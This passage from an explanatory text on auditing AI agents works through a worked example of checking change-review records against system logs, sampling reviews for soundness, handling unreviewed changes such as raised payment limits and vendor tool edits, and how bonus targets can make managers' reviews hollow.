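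An auditor from outside the teams that run the agents starts with the system logs instead. Eight of the 208 reviews turn out to be for changes that people dropped. The other 200 match a change in the logs, but 30 of those have an approval date after the change went live:

| | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed before going live | 170 | 65% |
| Reviewed afterwards | 30 | 12% |
| Never reviewed | 60 | 23% |
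| Total in the logs | 260 | 100% |

The auditor then picks 40 of the 170 timely reviews at random and repeats them. In four, the evidence doesn't support the decision. If the same 10% applies to all 170, about 153 changes had a timely, sound review, or 59% of the total. With a sample of 40, the true share of unsound reviews could be from about 3% to 24%, so the 59% could be between 50% and 64%. Repeating the 40 reviews takes 20 hours, at half an hour each.

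The 60 unreviewed changes need different responses. Suppose three were higher payment limits, 15 were new allow rules, and 42 were edits that outside providers had made to their tools. The company should restore the three old limits the same day and review any increase before applying it again. It should then find out who added the allow rules and whether anyone still needs them. Staff probably weren't careless about the 42 edits, because nobody told them the tools had changed. Automatically comparing tool definitions would catch such edits more effectively than another reminder to fill in forms.

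The logs may also miss some changes, such as silent model updates. The auditor can test the logs by making ten harmless changes of different kinds and checking whether all ten appear. If two are missing, the true share of unreviewed changes is probably higher than 23%.

Managers may also start doing reviews just to improve their figures. Suppose the company ties their bonuses to reviewing changes before they go live, and the share of changes with a timely review rises from 65% to 95% in the next quarter. If the share of those reviews that are sound falls from 90% to 60%, only 57% of changes have had a timely and sound review, down from 58.5%.
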